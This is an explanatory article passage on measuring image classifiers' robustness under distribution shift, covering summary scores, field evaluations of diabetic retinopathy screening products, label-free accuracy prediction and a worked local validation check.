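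In one of their tests, the researchers removed the many irrelevant road users from the shifted scenes. The last column below is recalculated from the published errors without the rate of predicted collisions, one of the five measures.

| | Quality | Stability | Stability without collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.512 | 0.991 | 0.93 |
| Naive predictor | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.85 |
| Wayformer | 3.103 | 0.917 | 0.86 |
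| SceneTransformer | 1.852 | 0.915 | 0.86 |
| AutoBot | 2.463 | 0.824 | 0.86 |

The naive predictor is more stable than three of the four real models, which is why Navarro and colleagues don't rely on stability alone. Without the collision measure, the naive predictor drops from second place to last. Collisions became rarer under the shift for every predictor except AutoBot, probably because there were fewer road users to hit. This drop counted as good performance in the average and offset larger errors in the predicted paths. MTR has a stability of 0.991, as if the shift had hardly affected it, but its other four errors were 21% to 26% higher in the shifted scenes.

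### The case for a single number

Someone choosing one model to deploy has to rank the candidates, and a table with 50 columns doesn't give a ranking. Without a summary score, readers will make their own, and developers can advertise whichever column favors their model. The benchmark's makers can prevent this by choosing a formula for the score before they see any results.

An average score is also less noisy than the individual scores. If a model is evaluated on four separate tests, each with a margin of error of 2.7 points, the margin for the average is about 1.4 points.

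One number besides ImageNet accuracy may capture most of what some robustness metrics have in common. Djolonga and colleagues removed the part of each metric that ImageNet accuracy could predict and looked for patterns in the remainder. Only one dimension stood out clearly from chance. Most of their metrics were forms of accuracy, though, so this doesn't conflict with Corso and colleagues' finding that calibration and OOD detection vary separately.

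The most defensible average weights each condition by how often it occurs in a particular use, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness. No single set of weights is right for every user, so a general leaderboard can let readers enter their own.

### What to show beside the rank

The most useful addition to a single ranking is the full table of scores, with the number of images and classes in each dataset. If a shift comes in several strengths, each strength needs its own score. Publishing every model's prediction for each image lets readers compare models with paired tests.

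A report should also state how the evaluators prepared the images, which data they used to choose settings, and which results they produced themselves. In Li, Zhang and Yuan's table, 10 of the 12 rows come from earlier papers, while they reran RLCF with their own optimisations. WATT, one of the methods whose results were copied, has an accuracy of 64.1% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 66.7% for CLIP without adaptation. WATT may have lowered CLIP's accuracy, or its developers may have started from a different setup.

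Finally, a report can show how much each method's rank changes when the evaluator leaves out one dataset at a time. In the same table, the top five methods and the last keep their ranks whichever of the four shifted datasets is left out. DiffTPT, which ranks eighth by the published OOD average, moves between sixth and tenth.

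## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

A hospital that buys an image classifier because of its scores on shifted test sets is predicting how the model will do on its own patients. The prediction relies on four assumptions:

- The shifts in the benchmark resemble the ones the model will meet.
- A label means the same at the new site as it did in the test.
- Errors cost about the same, so that it makes sense to count them equally.
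- People will use the output in the way the evaluators supposed.

Much of the field evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. A nurse or technician photographs the back of the eye, and a model helps decide whether the patient should see a specialist. The US regulator cleared the first product of this kind in 2018, so researchers have had time to study several such products in clinics.

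### Household photographs from different regions

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on pictures of household objects that people around the world took at home. The DollarStreet dataset has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. The researchers matched the classes to ImageNet's, then fitted a line to estimate how much accuracy on these pictures rose with each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet.

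| | Points gained per ImageNet point | Overall improvement across the models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 points |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 points |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 18.9 points |

A model that gained ten points on ImageNet would typically gain 14 or 15 on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, but only about five on DollarStreet. The overall improvement on GeoDE was 33.5 points, also well below the average of 62.8 for sketches, renditions and ObjectNet.

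Richards and colleagues also compared accuracy on pictures from Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on DollarStreet and 6.5 on GeoDE, while ResNets averaged 14.5 and 5.0. On DollarStreet, the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, progress on the standard test sets did not predict a smaller gap.

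The tripling is less bad than it sounds, because a model that is wrong almost everywhere can't have a large gap between regions. If accuracy rises from 5% to 20% in Africa and from 10% to 35% in Europe, the gap triples from 5 to 15 percentage points, while African users get four times as many right answers. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

The robustness methods hardly narrowed the regional gap. AugMix reduced it by about one point on DollarStreet and two on GeoDE, but each of the other four methods narrowed the gap on one dataset and widened it on the other. Retraining only the last layer of a Vision Transformer on DollarStreet pictures worked much better, raising accuracy on new DollarStreet pictures from 23.5% to 76.8% and reducing the regional gap from 17.1 points to 5.5.

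Such a large gain from retraining one layer suggests that the network already extracted most of the relevant detail, and that part of its low score came from a poor match between DollarStreet's classes and ImageNet's. But the retrained model also improved on GeoDE, from 65.4% to 77.0%, without training on any GeoDE images. Its gap on GeoDE shrank from 4.9 points to 1.6, so it had learned more than DollarStreet's labels. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have different gaps.

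### New hospitals and new cameras

In the WILDS tumour data, models that did equally well on slides from the training hospitals performed very differently on slides from a new hospital. Commercial products can vary as much. University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* describes a test of five companies' retinopathy products on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The products did not perform as well as their makers claimed.

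*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three products on photographs of the same 500 eyes, taken in northern India with a low-cost camera. The human grader found retinopathy in 27% of the gradable eyes, while one product reported it in 89% of all the eyes. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes that a product calls healthy, ranged from 14% to 96%. A product with US approval was withdrawn from the comparison early because its specificity was too low in an interim analysis.

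The researchers chose the product with the highest specificity, which had found 68% of the diseased eyes. After its maker spent four months changing it, they tested it on 343 patients at a community health centre. They report a sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes found) of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but they seem to have swapped the two figures. The product reported disease in 124 eyes and the human graders in 189, so it could have found at most 66% of the diseased eyes. A sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 99.6% would fit these counts.

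*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Google's system found 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was about equal. A model can therefore keep its accuracy in a clinic, but the Indian comparison shows that a buyer can't assume it will, even for an approved product.

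### What counts as disease

The same answers can score very differently under two definitions of a disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) reviews a test of IDx-DR, an early product for detecting retinopathy, on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. Three specialists graded the images by two standards, EURODIAB and ICDR. IDx-DR's sensitivity for cases that needed a referral was 91% under EURODIAB and 68% under ICDR, and its specificity was 84% and 86%, respectively.

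A clinic that used the ICDR criteria but had read only the EURODIAB result would expect IDx-DR to miss 9 of every 100 patients who needed referral, but it would miss 32. The published figures imply that ICDR put more patients in the referral group than EURODIAB did, and IDx-DR probably missed many of the additional patients.

Products also differ in what they report. Duggal and colleagues could compare the three products in their study only on whether an eye had any retinopathy, because the products did not consistently report its stage or whether the patient needed a referral.

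### What an error costs

Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose a clinic uses one of two hypothetical models to screen 10,000 patients, 3.7% of whom have severe disease.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 97% | 96% | 11 | 385 | 96.0% |
| Model Y | 80% | 99% | 74 | 96 | 98.3% |

Model Y is more accurate but misses almost seven times as many severe cases. It is the better choice only if missing a severe case does less harm than about five unnecessary referrals.

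Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report the 3.7% figure in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. After Google's system had screened about 600,000 patients, they checked its performance on a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Among photographs clear enough to grade, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

Only about half of the patients the system graded as severe were severe cases, because healthy eyes and milder cases were much more common. On a test set with equal numbers of severe and other cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 96% of the severe grades correct.

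The system graded four severe cases as moderate. The programme also refers moderate cases to a specialist, so every severe case in the sample got a referral and these errors did no harm. Plain accuracy would have counted these errors the same as grading four severe cases as healthy.

The system missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues also kept only photographs on which three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. Several of the researchers worked for Google or Verily, the companies behind the system.

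### Rejected photographs and missed appointments

A benchmark normally requires an answer for every image, but a clinical system may refuse to give one. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required.

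MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours. When the system worked, though, it could give a result in minutes instead of up to ten weeks.

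In India, Google's system still rejected 20.9% of the sampled photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. The share was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones. The 97.0% sensitivity therefore describes a younger group than the people who came for screening.

By contrast, the quality filter in the product that Duggal and colleagues deployed was too lax. It accepted 99.5% of the eyes, while human graders rejected about 7%, many of which had cataracts. A lax filter can give patients false reassurance, though a strict one sends healthy people to a specialist.

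A correct referral also helps only if the patient goes. Of 64 people that programme referred, the researchers know of only nine who saw a doctor. They reached just 28 by telephone, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved.

Language models have a similar problem when people write their own questions. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers wrote the prompts.

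### Photographs of screens and prints

Real-world tests are expensive, so it would help to know which pictures are most worth testing. Wei and colleagues examined this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from screens or prints. The study covered 44 classifiers, 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions.

For each classifier, Wei and colleagues started with the clean pictures it classified correctly. They applied nine synthetic corruptions to each picture at two strengths and averaged the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class over the 18 altered copies. They treated pictures with a low average as risky, then counted how many of the failures on recaptured pictures fell within the riskiest 20%.

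| How to choose the 20% | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average over 18 changes of geometry or brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average over 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |

If 150 of 1,000 pictures would fail on a screen, choosing 200 to recapture by their corruption scores would find about 100 of the failures, while choosing by clean confidence would find 87. The corruption scores carried information about individual pictures, not just difficult classes. When the researchers swapped the scores between pictures of the same class, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints.

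The gain applies only to mild conditions, in which the classifiers were still right at least 40% of the time on average. On the most extreme prints, the ranking was close to chance (AUROC 0.51). Even a perfect ranking would be of little use there, because if the classifiers fail on 90% of the pictures, a fifth of the pictures can contain at most 22% of the failures.

The 20% budget doesn't include the computing time for the 18 extra runs on each picture. The researchers also first explored the method on the same pictures they used to evaluate it, though its lead over clean confidence remained when they swapped the two halves of the data.

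These results don't show that synthetic corruptions can rank models for real use, because the method ranks pictures separately for each model. Suppose Model A fails on 50 recaptured pictures and Model B on 200, and for each model the riskiest fifth of the pictures contains 67% of the failures. The method works equally well for both, so the 67% figure doesn't show which model fails less. When Wei and colleagues used summaries of the synthetic results to predict how whole models would perform under mild real conditions, the benefit depended on what they predicted and which baseline they used for comparison.

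### Predicting accuracy without labels

A new site usually has plenty of unlabelled pictures, so researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy there from its outputs alone. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts from labelled ordinary pictures. If the model gets 80% of them right, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 80% of its answers exceed, say 0.62. If only 65% of its answers at the new site exceed 0.62, the predicted accuracy there is 65%.

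Any method that predicts accuracy from confidence alone fails when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't. In the earlier example, it would predict the same accuracy for the 100 ordinary answers and the 100 shifted ones.

Another method estimates accuracy on shifted data from how often models agree, which can be measured without labels. For some shifts, the line relating models' agreement on ordinary data to their agreement on shifted data nearly matches the line for their accuracies. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ordinary pictures and 78% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 66%. The line through these points maps 85% to 72%, so a model with 85% accuracy on ordinary pictures should get about 72% of the shifted ones right. But models can also agree on wrong answers, for example if they all mistake a new hospital's stain for a tumour.

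*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting model accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy, and called a method effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows the four best methods overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its label on altered copies of a picture. COTT compares the predicted labels on the new data with the mix of true labels in ordinary data.

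| | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest level | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam (new camera sites) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

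Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none was effective on either camera-trap dataset, iWildCam or Terra Incognita. Two were effective on Camelyon17, but neither is among the four methods in the table. When the correlation is negative, the model predicted to do best tends to be one of the worst.

Yu and colleagues suspect that misleading clues cause many of the failures. In CelebA, a dataset of face images, most blond people in the training set are women, so models confidently label blond men "not blond". The methods worked much better when the researchers divided another dataset into groups by class, which creates no such clue.

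A high rank correlation doesn't mean the predicted accuracy is right, because a method could overestimate every model by the same amount. The ten methods also don't include ordinary accuracy, which ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, so a rank correlation of 0.99 there may add little. A sharp fall in predicted accuracy is a good reason to start labelling data, but an unchanged prediction is poor evidence that the model still works.

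### A check with 400 local examples

A site can assess performance in real use more reliably by labelling some of its own data. Suppose a clinic draws 400 photographs at random from normal working days, one per patient, and labels them by the standard it uses for treatment. It keeps blurred photographs in the sample and records how many the model rejects. Nobody uses the sample to adjust the model. The table gives invented results for this check, for two smaller groups within the sample, and for a stability test on 100 patients.

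| Check | Result | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 400 | 320 right (80%) | 76% to 84% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 88% − 80% = 8 points | 4 to 12 points |
| Sensitivity for severe disease | 14 of 15 cases found (93%) | 70% to 99% |
| Accuracy with one older camera | 32 of 40 right (80%) | 65% to 90% |
| Label changes on a second photograph | 8 of 100 patients | 4% to 15% |

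The standard error of the overall accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 points, which gives a margin of about 4 points either way. Halving that margin would take 1,600 labels. Estimates for severe disease are much less precise, because at a prevalence of 3.7% the sample contains only about 15 severe cases. A clinic that cares mostly about those cases should collect more of them separately and calculate sensitivity from that collection.

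In this example the model is clearly overconfident. Overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others can cancel out in the average gap, so the clinic should also compare confidence with accuracy in a few large groups. Small groups would inflate the measured ECE by chance. Even with five groups of 80, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have a measured ECE of about 0.036. If the clinic plans to act only on confident answers, it should count the errors among answers above its threshold and measure the share of patients left for a person to examine. It can choose a new threshold on half of the sample and test it on the other half.

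To measure stability, staff can photograph 100 patients twice within a few minutes and count how often the model's prediction changes. They don't need correct labels for this count. If they also add correct labels and keep both predictions for each patient, they can count how many changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

A trial alongside the usual procedure can measure what the labels don't cover, such as the time per patient, the share of rejected photographs and the number of referred patients who reach a specialist. The accuracy check also needs repeating as cameras, staff and patients change. Google's retinopathy system was checked each quarter on about 400 randomly chosen images from across all its sites. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a similar safeguard from an evaluation of England's screening programme, in which people examine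 every case the software marks as diseased and a random 10% of those it marks as healthy.
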